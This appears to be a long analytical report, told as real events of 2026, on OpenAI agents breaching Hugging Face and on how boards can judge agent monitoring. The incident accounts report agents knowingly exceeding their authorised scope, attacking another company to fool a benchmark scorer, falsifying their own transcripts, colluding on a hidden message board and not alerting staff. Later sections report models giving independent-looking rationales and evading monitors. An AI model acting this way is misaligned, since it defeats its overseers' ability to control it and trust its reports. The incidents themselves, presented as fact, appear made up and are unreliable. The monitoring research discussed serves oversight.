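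The number of alerts may be more useful to a board than any single alert. After the breach, OpenAI ran its monitors over millions of stored runs and found that probing of off-limits systems had increased during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. If bad runs in the illustration rose from 10 to 300 a month while false alarms stayed steady, monthly alerts would rise from 1,009 to about 1,270. A count of that size varies randomly by about 32 either way, so the increase would be obvious even though most of the alerts would still be false. A chart of monthly alerts would have taken fairly little effort to produce for directors.

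### How long other breaches went unnoticed

The delay between an act and somebody noticing it differs enormously between cases, even within one company.

| Case | Earliest act | First notice by the company | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: message board | 12 May | Late May, by an internal team | Two weeks |
| OpenAI: breach of Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July, by comparing records with Hugging Face | Nine days |
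| Anthropic: breaches during evaluations | April, at the earliest | Late July, after OpenAI's disclosure | Up to three months |
| OpenAI: internet access in training | 20 September | The same day, by the new monitor | Under 15 minutes |

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) places the discovery after OpenAI had made its own incident public. The order of events suggests that Anthropic went back through its records once it knew what to look for, and that it had received no live alert at the time. If so, the records were good enough for a later audit to reveal the breaches, but the audit started only because another company had disclosed a similar incident.

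OpenAI's September incident is the best evidence so far for live monitoring. During a training run, a model exploited a fault in the network's address system to reach the internet. According to Business Today, the monitor flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going. Unlike the replay, the incident was unexpected. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused other tool use by its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. Although the timings are OpenAI's own and the model still had time to send queries to an outside chatbot, human review within 18 minutes is a great improvement on nine days.

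### What the directors heard, and when

OpenAI hasn't published the date on which its directors first learned of the breach. In its first statement, dated 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it was "regularly briefing" the board's Safety and Security Committee on the new controls and their impact. This suggests it had contacted the committee by then, a day after staff had made the link to Hugging Face. On 24 July, the company told Fortune (2026) that the committee was overseeing its review. According to the technical report, teams reported regularly to executive leadership during the response. The report describes the committee's oversight in general terms and gives no dates for its briefings.

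OpenAI also hasn't said whether any director knew about the late-May observation, the 27 June alert or the compromised server of 5 July. It seems unlikely that they knew about the message board, since the leaders running the July response didn't. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the trial between Elon Musk and Sam Altman that it had delayed some releases, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign concerned with OpenAI's restructuring. But OpenAI never meant to release the main model in the breach, an internal prototype, so the committee had no release of that model to delay.

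Warnings from employees reached more senior people than the security alerts did. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of a New York Times report of 29 September. The Times, which saw the messages, reported that two employees emailed top executives months before the breach to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to keep releases on time, and the employees said that no new security measures followed. If the Times account is right, the executives had been told about the gap in monitoring that OpenAI later named as a cause of the breach. As in the Boeing case, much would depend in court on whether the emails reached the directors.

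Staff may now be more reluctant to write such emails. In early October, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team, two of whom had worked on the breach investigation. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that the three then published a letter urging the company to preserve its ability to monitor its advanced models closely. They also wrote that the dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak up. OpenAI says the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and has not linked the dismissals to the investigation. Either way, a board that relies on employees to report what the monitors miss has reason to ask what happened.

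A 24-hour rule like Boeing's would have required OpenAI to tell its directors about the compromised server by about 6 July, the day before the tests resumed. But the directors would not have heard about the message board, because the people leading the response did not know about it.

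## After the Hugging Face breach: what investigators could establish from the records

Three groups reconstructed the July breach, each from different records. Hugging Face had its own servers' logs and some files that the agents had left on an outside machine. OpenAI had everything its systems had kept, including the agents' written reasoning. Two METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices and worked from about 1,300 transcripts. The accounts broadly agree on how and when the agents got in, but differ somewhat on why they did it. Hugging Face couldn't read the agents' reasoning, so it had no direct way to tell whether they knew they were breaking the rules.

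### What Hugging Face could reconstruct

When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, it had a log of more than 17,000 events and, with the help of AI agents, could already describe how the intruder got in. The agents sorted through the log in hours, a job that would usually take days, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company had first tried commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked its requests because the log was full of attack code and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run on their own machines.

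A fuller reconstruction followed on 27 July, and Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces its summary. From logs outside its own servers, Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions taken between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July. The agents had taken over a sandbox that a customer rented from Modal, a cloud company, and used it as a base for the attack. While expelling them, Hugging Face retrieved some of their logs from it and matched the commands with its own platform records. GLM-5.2 deciphered most of the attack code, which the agents had encrypted and sent in pieces. Without the sandbox logs, Hugging Face would have seen the commands that reached its servers but little of the preparation.

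The intrusion's busiest day was 11 July, with 7,677 actions, and the count fell to 3,892 the next day, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a company blog post. Traffic on the agents' message board inside OpenAI also peaked on 11 July. The two records came from different systems, so the match is good evidence that the timing in both is roughly correct.

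Hugging Face also drew conclusions about intent from the actions alone. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the reconstruction, told Fortune (2026) that the agent ran every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates it. He inferred from this that the agent was exploring cautiously and "wasn't trying to break things". The only customer content the agent opened was five datasets whose names suggested a link to ExploitGym or CyberGym, a similar test. Hugging Face inferred that the agent wanted to steal the solutions and cheat, which later proved partly right.

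Hugging Face's summary refers throughout to "the agent", but METR and Redwood later counted about 700 agents that took part in the attack. Many of them sent commands through the same hijacked sandbox, which probably made them hard for outsiders to tell apart. OpenAI's directors could not have learned from Hugging Face's reconstruction whether one agent had gone wrong or 700 had joined in, which are very different problems for a board.

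### How METR and Redwood investigated

OpenAI and METR agreed on the terms of the investigation on 29 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) lists seven questions the investigators were to answer: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question and set the period the investigation would cover. That period formally began on 26 June, when agents first gained administrator access to Artifactory, but the investigators saw only one transcript from before 7 July.

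The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they relied on OpenAI staff to supply the data they asked for. They also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment but accepted free credits for running OpenAI's models, and used about $400,000 worth. The investigators had planned one two-day visit but made three because they kept finding that they had too little of the record.

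| Visit | Transcripts they had | Share of the agents' activity covered |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | Unknown at the time |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | Roughly 30% |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | A little over 90% |

OpenAI had chosen the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the first visit, the investigators offered either to wait for broader data or to publish with a clear warning about the gaps. OpenAI chose the warning because collecting everything would take much longer. To test the gaps during the second visit, the investigators looked for the agents that had written 15 board messages about the attack and found only three. OpenAI then repeated the test on about 300 messages, arrived at the figure of roughly 30%, and invited the investigators back.

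For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler search for every ExploitGym run between 7 and 13 July that used either of the two models involved and mentioned the message board's location. The investigators drew 100 board messages at random and traced 99 of them to an agent in the enlarged set or to a script it had written. If more than about 4.7% of messages had come from agents outside the set, the chance of tracing at least 99 would have been less than 5%. The set therefore almost certainly included nearly all the agents that used the main board, but it could still be missing agents that joined the attack without using the board.

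Wijk and colleagues did not learn until their third visit, when they had the extra data, that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. An earlier search for deception had missed this. A report published after the second visit would have been based on less than a third of the activity and would have omitted the falsification.

The transcripts also had no times for individual actions, and OpenAI told the investigators that it could not feasibly add them in the time available. The investigators estimated them from moments when an agent saw the real time, for instance by running a command that prints the date. When they tested this method by hiding known times and estimating them, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes, though the worst was off by about nine hours. A company that wants to audit its agents could avoid the need for such estimates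 by recording the time of each action.

### AI agents reading the transcripts of AI agents

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), far more than three people could read in six days. Wijk and colleagues gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. OpenAI first had to switch off its cyber filters for this work, and Hugging Face had met the same sort of obstacle. A company that may need to investigate its own agents should arrange in advance to have a model that can read the evidence without being blocked.

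The investigators say these analysis agents were often unreliable. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. For example, one agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository under a harmless description, and the analysis agent's account did not make clear that this was malicious.

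Another worry is that GPT-5.6 Sol, whose analysis the investigators used, was also one of the two models in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in its analysis but are not confident that they would have caught one. Running another developer's open-weight model on OpenAI's machines, even for part of the work, would have given them a second opinion from a model uninvolved in the incident.

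Most of the counts in their report come from these classifications, which people spot-checked. The quotations are much firmer evidence than the percentages, but they can't show how common something was.

### What only the written reasoning could show

OpenAI explains the agents' motive much as Hugging Face does, saying they inferred that Hugging Face might host models, datasets and solutions relevant to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues conclude that most of the agents instead wanted to find out how the test's automated scorer worked.

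Their explanation starts with the tasks. ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the weakness the agent is told to use. To pass, an agent must obtain a flag, which is secret data meant to prove that it broke in. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to generate the flags without breaking in. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they believed the scorer would check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. So they thought they also had to fool the scorer, and they hoped to find clues about it at Hugging Face.

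OpenAI had not set up any such check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it had worked out. If this account is right, hundreds of agents broke into another company's systems largely to get around this nonexistent check.

The evidence for the account is decent but not conclusive. The investigators had their analysis agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour with the most new arrivals. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts, so most had both aims. The scorer was the main motive for about 60% and solutions for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the classifications closely, and say the two motives are often hard to separate.

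The agents' motive affects what a company should fix. If they wanted answers, the obvious step is to store the answers more securely. If they were driven by impossible tasks and a mistaken belief about the scorer, the company should remove the broken tasks and give agents an acceptable way to report that a task can't be done. The second fix would probably help in either case, since an agent with a solvable task has less reason to look for answers elsewhere.

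The reasoning gives clearer evidence of whether the agents knew the attack was unauthorized. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." An action log would look the same whether an agent had misread its instructions or knowingly broken them. Clearer instructions might prevent a misreading, but they would have done little to stop an agent that already understood the rule.

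A search of all 1,300 or so transcripts found between three and six in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none of those agents did so. One wrote, "We can notify? No user." Others reasoned that reporting was not their task, or raised their concern on the message board.

The agents did sometimes consult one another. One found that it could use an email account through the hijacked sandbox and considered writing to a dataset's owner to request access. It asked the other agents on the board for consent or a veto. Another agent objected that this would be social engineering, which means tricking a person into giving access, and the first agent dropped the idea. So at least one agent would give way to an objection in the middle of an attack. It could easily reach other agents but had no obvious way to reach OpenAI's staff. A reporting channel might have produced some warnings, though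 none of the agents that wished for one looked for one.

Approvals on the message board were unreliable because any agent could post under any name. On 13 July one agent admitted that it had accidentally posted as another and set off an action. Agents then began to sign important messages cryptographically, and by the end of the day 19 of them had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. An auditor with only the message board would have seen many approvals but had little assurance of who gave them. The investigators could trace nearly every message to its author only because they also had the transcripts.

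All these findings assume that the agents' written reasoning reflected why they acted as they did. Wijk and colleagues could not test this assumption on the internal model behind about 95% of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident.

### Can an unaltered log contain false entries?

Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked* (2026) opened by reporting that OpenAI's agents had in some cases tried to conceal their behaviour. Wijk and colleagues found that agents frequently tried to get past automated security checks, and that when they tampered with their own transcripts, they did so to fool the scorer. Attempts to mislead people were rare, and the clearest ones, such as the harmless description on the malicious code, were aimed at Hugging Face rather than OpenAI's staff.

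At least 20% of the agents in the dataset showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain at least one falsified tool call, where the transcript shows the agent running one command but something else happened. One agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but its transcript shows the output as "SPOOFTEST". Every case the investigators found was a small, obvious test of the technique.

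In its short summary, Redwood Research adds that the investigators did not see agents edit the source of truth for the transcripts between 7 and 13 July. This is compatible with the previous finding because OpenAI's system recorded what the agent's tools reported. Some agents took control of the reporting software and made it report something false. The system recorded that report accurately, so the transcript could be false without anyone altering it afterwards. Agents also edited some log files inside their own test environments, but this did not affect OpenAI's transcripts, which came from a different mechanism.

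A company could therefore truthfully tell its board that no agent had altered its logs, even though one transcript in fourteen contained a false entry. Directors given this assurance should also ask where the log gets its information and whether the agent can interfere with that source. Cryptographic sealing would not rule out such interference, because it only protects entries after they are recorded, including any that were false from the start.

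The investigators could spot the falsified entries partly because the agents discussed them. After the "SPOOFTEST" result, the agent noted in its reasoning that the spoof had worked. The agents also had to set up the technique through earlier actions, which remain visible in the transcript. A separate search found no agent planning to disguise its reasoning to fool the scorer, and one agent wondered whether its thoughts were logged. The investigators could therefore use the written reasoning to check the action log in this incident, but it would be a weaker check on agents that expected a scorer to read it.

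Records held by somebody else are harder for an agent to falsify. An agent can change Hugging Face's server responses in its own transcript, but to change Hugging Face's logs it would have to break into the system that keeps them. Comparing the two companies' records entry by entry would be a good way to find out whether any falsified tool calls concealed part of the attack.

The figure of 7% is probably too low. The search that produced it missed falsified entries by the agent that had founded the message board, and subtler falsification would be harder to find. The record is also incomplete, because when a test environment reset itself, it erased the agent's recent activity from the transcript. The investigators estimate that this removed 3% to 4% of what agents did after finding the board. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the board's contents, agents had gained administrator control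 of a cluster that ran the board's server. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents had materially altered the messages, but they could not check because they had no transcripts from the last days before the copy was made.

### The terms of access

OpenAI chose the period and the first sets of transcripts, agreed on the questions with the investigators, and could remove any non-public information from the finished report. It limited the published version to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, citing the need to protect its intellectual property. The private version had more than a hundred, and the published version paraphrases some of those it does not quote. OpenAI also commented on several drafts, and the investigators made corrections and changed the emphasis and tone.

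Wijk and colleagues state on their cover page that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. This partly answers concerns about redaction. They also acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they knew a report might discourage the next company from inviting outsiders in. They write that this affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but that they stand by their conclusions.

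OpenAI's conduct gives some support to that answer. It supplied the larger dataset that revealed the falsified tool calls, and it let the investigators publish the finding. If it had been set on a flattering report, it would have had an easy excuse to stop after the second visit.

The narrow scope is harder to defend. The terms excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the compromise of its systems went, how it ran its own investigation and whether its planned repairs were adequate. Directors most need a view on these subjects that does not come from management. OpenAI brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, but they worked for OpenAI. METR and Redwood did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

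Readers can't always reconcile the two reports. OpenAI writes that on 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agent found and posted two working credentials. The other 12 may not have worked, or one report may be wrong.

A bigger gap is why so many of the agents stopped when they did. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment. By early that day, all eleven agents that the analysis ranked as the attack's most important coordinators had stopped too. The investigators suspect that some outside process ended the runs, but they do not know what it was. Hugging Face did not shut out the remaining agents until the following day. Most of the attack may therefore have ended for a reason unrelated to anyone's defences, and directors would want to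 know that before crediting those defences.

METR had published a fuller plan for such investigations on 28 July, a day before it agreed terms with OpenAI. The plan covered three questions that those terms left out: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour and what would correct it.

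It would have been most useful to investigate how training shaped the model, and OpenAI's account suggests where to start. On 8 May, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet from files on Google Drive, with no internet access. According to OpenAI, it tried to get out through Artifactory, failed, and left a stray file there. Four days later, the first note from one agent to others appeared in the same place. The main model in the July attack was in training while agents had both the notes and a way onto the internet, and training may have rewarded it for using them. To find out, an outsider would need the training records and some way to run experiments on the model, but OpenAI removed some details of the training from its published report and has encrypted the model. Encryption was a sensible precaution, but a company could still keep a copy, without tools or network access, for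 investigators to test.

The investigators' access also ended when they left the building. In several footnotes, Wijk and colleagues explain that they added an episode after leaving and could not go back to confirm a detail. A forensic review would need a copy of the records preserved outside OpenAI's control. Such a copy would matter if OpenAI were charged under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. A post on Schneier on Security raised the question of why nobody was bringing that charge. A prosecutor could use the METR and Redwood report as a guide to the evidence but would need the original transcripts to prove the charge.

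### What a sample of runs can establish

Suppose an auditor reads 3,000 of a company's agent runs, chosen at random, and finds no violations. If the true rate of violations is p, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%. The auditor can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.1%. In a company with a million runs a month, a rate of 0.1% means 1,000 violations a month.

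If n runs are all clean, the limit is about 3/n. To lower the limit to one run in 100,000, the auditor would have to read about 300,000 runs. The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every violation. If the auditor, or the model doing the reading, catches only half of them, the limit for 3,000 clean runs doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%.

Small samples provide much weaker evidence. Wijk and colleagues looked through 10 to 30 transcripts to see whether the agents understood that the attack was unintended, and found no agent that had concluded it was part of the task. Even a random sample of 30 could have missed this belief if as many as one agent in ten held it.

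OpenAI selected almost all of the 1,300 transcripts in the main set because they mentioned the message board, so the finding that 7% contained falsified tool calls applies to agents that had found the board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If the total were 30,000 and none of the others had falsified anything, the overall rate would be about 0.3%. No one outside OpenAI can say whether the others did, because the investigators had no random sample of those runs.

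The agents on the board also did not act independently. After one posted a working method for falsifying tool calls, dozens copied it. The 3/n limit applies only when runs are independent, so 1,300 linked runs provide less evidence than 1,300 independent ones.

However, OpenAI's keyword search was the right method for explaining the attack. A random sample of 1,300 of the 30,000 runs would have included only about 52 of the roughly 1,200 agents that used the message board, too few to reconstruct who had told whom to do what. Directors who also want to know how often their company's agents misbehave when nobody has reported an incident would have to commission a separate random sample.

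## Hint experiments: whether written reasoning shows why a model decided

METR and Redwood had to assume that the written reasoning of the agents that attacked Hugging Face reflected the real causes of their actions. Researchers have tested this assumption on other models by adding a hint to a question, confirming that the hint changed the model's answer, and checking whether the written reasoning mentioned it.

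### How a hint experiment works

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint at a wrong answer, such as a note that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep the case only if the model switched to C.
4. Read the reasoning from the second attempt and record whether it acknowledges the hint.

Suppose a model answers 200 questions and the hint makes it switch to the hinted answer on 50 of them. If its reasoning acknowledges the hint in 15 of those 50 cases, the faithfulness rate is 15/50, or 30%. The other 150 questions don't count, because the model didn't switch to the hinted answer and the researchers have no known cause to look for in its reasoning.

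Anthropic ran a large hint experiment in 2025 for *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues). It tested six kinds of hint on two models, both since replaced by newer ones. Young (2026) gives the main results in *Lie to Me*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1's did so in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so the length of an explanation did not show that it was complete.

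Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and model size did not predict them. Two models with 32 billion parameters had rates of 56% and 81%.

DeepSeek-R1 was in both studies, and its acknowledgement rate was 39% in the first and 74.8% in Young's. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the hosted model may have changed, and that his definition of acknowledgement was broader. If one model's rate can nearly double between two versions of the test, a retailer can't assume that a published rate applies to its own agent.

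The choice of grader also affects the results. Young's first method mainly searched for words that pointed to the hint, such as "professor", and a panel of three models judged the texts that had none. In the second method, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint to reach its answer.

| Hint | What the model reads | Acknowledged, by word search and panel | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 |
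|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | It chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this answer | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Metadata | Tags that appear to contain the answer key | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Grader hacking | The automated grader expects this answer | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Unethical information | Somebody got this answer through unauthorized access | 88.4% | 79.4% |

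The sixth hint moved the wrong answer to position A and changed too few answers to compare. For the professor hint, the two methods differ by 43 points. Much of the gap presumably comes from reasoning that mentions the professor but argues for his answer on other grounds. Young concludes that reasoning acknowledges social pressure least often and rule-breaking most often. But the professor hint ranks highest in the word search, so this ranking depends on the grader.

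Young also cites an experiment on 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1's reasoning acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Most of what influences a working agent is meant to help it, including the policy documents and customer histories it retrieves. If the puzzle result holds more widely, these ordinary influences would be the least likely to appear in the agent's written reasoning.

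People who see only the final answer learn much less than people who also see the reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) sorted 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. In 55.4%, the reasoning mentioned the hint and the answer did not, while the reverse happened in 0.5%. *Value Leakage* (2026) studied answers that a model's own values had influenced, and monitors again did much worse when they saw only the response to the user. The refused customer and a director who gets a copy of the refusal both see only that response.

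### Is reasoning false if it leaves out a cause?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that these experiments confuse incomplete reasoning with false reasoning. Written reasoning compresses a large computation into a short text, so it can omit one cause and still describe others correctly. Their own hint experiments on three small models gave results similar to the earlier ones, and at least 80% of the changed answers came with reasoning that did not mention the hint. They then tested whether that reasoning had still affected the answer.

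In one test, researchers replaced all of the model's written reasoning with three dots and asked for the answer again. More than 20% of the answers changed in many settings, and 60% changed in one, so the reasoning had contributed to those answers. The researchers also used a method that makes a model unlearn a single reasoning step. For one of the models, this changed at least half of the answers they could test.

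A hint can also affect the answer through reasoning that never mentions the hint. A hint that the answer is C might lead a model to write arguments for C, and those arguments might lead it to choose C. Zaman and Srivastava found that part of a hint's effect did pass through the written reasoning. In the refund case, an angry message from the customer could have led the agent to focus on the 30-day limit, which could then have led it to refuse. The reasoning would accurately show the limit's role but omit the message's. If the retailer responded by rewriting its refund policy, it would not address the message's effect on the agent.

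The researchers also sampled many responses to the same question and counted how often at least one mentioned the hint. With 16 attempts and the professor hint, one model came close to 90%, while the other two stayed below 50%. Extra attempts made little difference for hints hidden in metadata or visual markers. Even the result near 90% could reflect a low rate per attempt. If each attempt had the same 13% chance of mentioning the professor, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%, but a director asking about the desk has the reasoning from only one attempt.

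Zaman and Srivastava are right that failing to mention a hint does not make all of the written reasoning false. But a board that wants to prevent another bad refusal still needs to know the cause that was left out.

### When faithfulness and monitorability come apart

A monitor can sometimes predict an action from reasoning that omits its cause. Suppose the refund agent refuses late requests from customers who write in capital letters. In these cases its reasoning always turns curt and cites the 30-day limit, but never mentions the capitals. A monitor could learn to predict the refusals from the curt tone without identifying the capitals as the cause. A monitor can also miss an error when the reasoning is complete. An agent might write out every step that led to a tax calculation, and a monitor with too little knowledge of tax law might miss that one step is wrong.

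Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, argue from two experiments that evidence for one property does not establish the other. In the first, a professor's endorsement changed some of a model's answers to factual questions. A monitor given both the reasoning and the correct answers correctly classified all 22 test cases as changed or unchanged. But the model gave the professor's answer in the changed cases and the correct answer in the others, so a simple rule that ignored the reasoning would have done as well. About 73% of the reasoning texts mentioned the professor, but the researchers could not show that these mentions reflected how the endorsement affected the answer, partly because seven attempts to locate its effect inside the model failed.

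In the other experiment, a model examined code for security flaws, and a jury of three OpenAI models graded its analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury had the code, the reasoning, the model's answer and a reference answer. It matched the human grade in 42% of cases, whereas grading every analysis as correct would have matched 53%. Across three models, it marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. In one of these analyses, the model wrote that null characters hidden in a text would make a program reserve too little memory. The jury accepted this, although the functions involved all stop at the same null character and the program had reserved enough space.

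This experiment clearly shows that a monitor can fail even when it has all the information it needs. It is weaker evidence that the reasoning was faithful at the time. Li and colleagues changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases by altering its internal activity, but random alterations also changed it in 5 to 11 cases.

One proposal is that anyone making a claim about written reasoning should specify which links they have tested: from the model's computation to the text, from the text to the answer, and from the record to the monitor's verdict. In the example given, a university audits a tutoring assistant. The evidence supports using the monitor to flag answers swayed by an authority, in cases like those tested, but not showing students the reasoning as an account of how the assistant reached its answer. A retailer could apply the same rule to its transparency report, where "we monitor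 our agent's reasoning" and "our agent explains its decisions" would need different evidence.

### How OpenAI scores monitorability

OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, December 2025) measures the monitor's success directly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes its three types of test:

- **Intervention:** researchers change something, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor judges whether the change influenced the answer.
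- **Process:** the task has few valid solutions, such as a proof that needs certain theorems, and the monitor identifies the steps the model took.
- **Outcome-property:** researchers can measure some property of the result, such as whether a coding agent cheated on its tests, and the monitor predicts it.

The monitor receives only the reasoning, only the actions and outputs, or everything. Its score (g-mean²) is the share of real cases it flags multiplied by the share of innocent cases it doesn't flag. A monitor that flags every case or none scores 0.

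Intervention tests need an adjustment, because a model may sometimes give the hinted answer without the hint. *OwlSight* (2026) sets out the formula. Let X = 1 when the hint is present, Y = 1 when the model gives the hinted answer, and Z = 1 when the monitor flags the hint's influence. The smallest share of hinted answers that the hint must have caused is

q = [P(Y=1 | X=1) − P(Y=1 | X=0)] / P(Y=1 | X=1).

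The score is then

g-mean² = min(1, P(Z=1 | X=1, Y=1) / q) × √(TNR₀ × TNR₁).

TNR₀ is the share of no-hint runs that the monitor correctly leaves unflagged. TNR₁ is the same share for runs where the model received the hint but did not give the hinted answer.

Suppose a model answers one question 40 times without a hint and 40 times with a hint pointing to C. It chooses C in 8 runs without the hint and 20 with it, so the hint caused at least 12 of those 20 choices, and q is 12/20 = 0.6. If the monitor flags 9 of the 20 runs, or 45%, its detection score is 0.45/0.6 = 0.75. If it also does not flag 36 of the 40 runs without the hint and 18 of the 20 hinted runs that avoided C, both true negative rates are 0.9. The overall score is 0.75 × 0.9, or about 0.68.

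Researchers drop questions on which the hint has no positive effect. Chance can make a useless hint appear to have a strong effect, so the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses one set of responses to choose the questions and another to calculate the score.

The score can't show which runs the hint changed. In the example, at least 12 of the 20 answers came from the hint, but nobody knows which 12, so a monitor could be credited for flagging the wrong ones. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) explains that the hint caused an answer only if the model would not have given that answer without it, and nobody observes what the model would have done without it. The director asking about the desk has the same problem, because rerunning the request many times with and without the courier's delay would show the retailer how the delay affects such requests in general, but not whether it mattered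 in the original run.

In the system card, OpenAI restates its main finding that monitors that can read a model's reasoning do substantially better than monitors that see only its actions. Longer reasoning also generally makes a model easier to monitor. Actions are often enough to reveal something highly destructive, but they are much less useful for telling deliberate poor work from an honest mistake, which is the kind of thing a board wants to know when it asks why a model acted as it did.

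These tests may overstate how well monitors work if the planted influence is easy to spot. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) compared nudges that a model was told to act on with nudges it was not told to act on. Monitors detected the first kind more often, by 46, 11 and 42 percentage points in three settings. They also raised more false alarms with that kind, and in the setting with the 11-point gain, the false alarms cancelled out the benefit. A refund agent would seldom be told to let a customer's tone sway it, so its case resembles the second kind, which is harder to detect.

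### Why GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, acknowledges that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning is less likely to include incriminating information. The system card attributes most of the drop to shorter reasoning, which is more often empty or nearly empty. At medium reasoning effort, Astra scored lower than Sol on almost all the tests when the monitor saw only the reasoning. When OpenAI compared texts of equal length, the gap narrowed as the texts got longer.

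On two tests the gap remained even for long texts. In one, Patient Opinion, researchers added a patient's view to a health question. The view shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning gave a sensible medical argument that didn't mention it, which OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale". In the other, a set of impossible coding tasks, Astra's reasoning often described a workaround for cheating as ordinary code organisation, while Sol's described it more openly as getting round the rule. OpenAI doesn't regard this wording as proof of deliberate concealment.

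Monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol. Part of the improvement is real, since Astra's final answers cited the planted influence more often in two tests. In another test, Astra scored better because it was worse at hiding a leak. When the monitor saw the whole record, Astra generally scored lower than Sol, so its more revealing actions did not make up for its less revealing reasoning.

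OpenAI also tested how well its models follow instructions about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. For texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%. In one example, OpenAI told Astra not to think about the question at all. Astra's reasoning described sunlight crossing a wooden desk, but its answer was still correct. Astra could also sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when told to.

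OpenAI defends Astra by arguing that it behaves better than Sol. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, a monitor flagged Astra for serious misconduct 34 times and Sol 73 times. But OpenAI's own tests suggest that monitors miss more when they watch Astra, so missed cases could explain some of the difference. They probably don't explain all of it, because many of the flagged acts, such as deleting data, are visible without the reasoning.

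### What training can do to written reasoning

Companies train reasoning models partly by having them attempt tasks, scoring the attempts and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader can read the reasoning, it may give a lower score when the reasoning mentions bad behaviour. The model may then learn to continue the behaviour without mentioning it.

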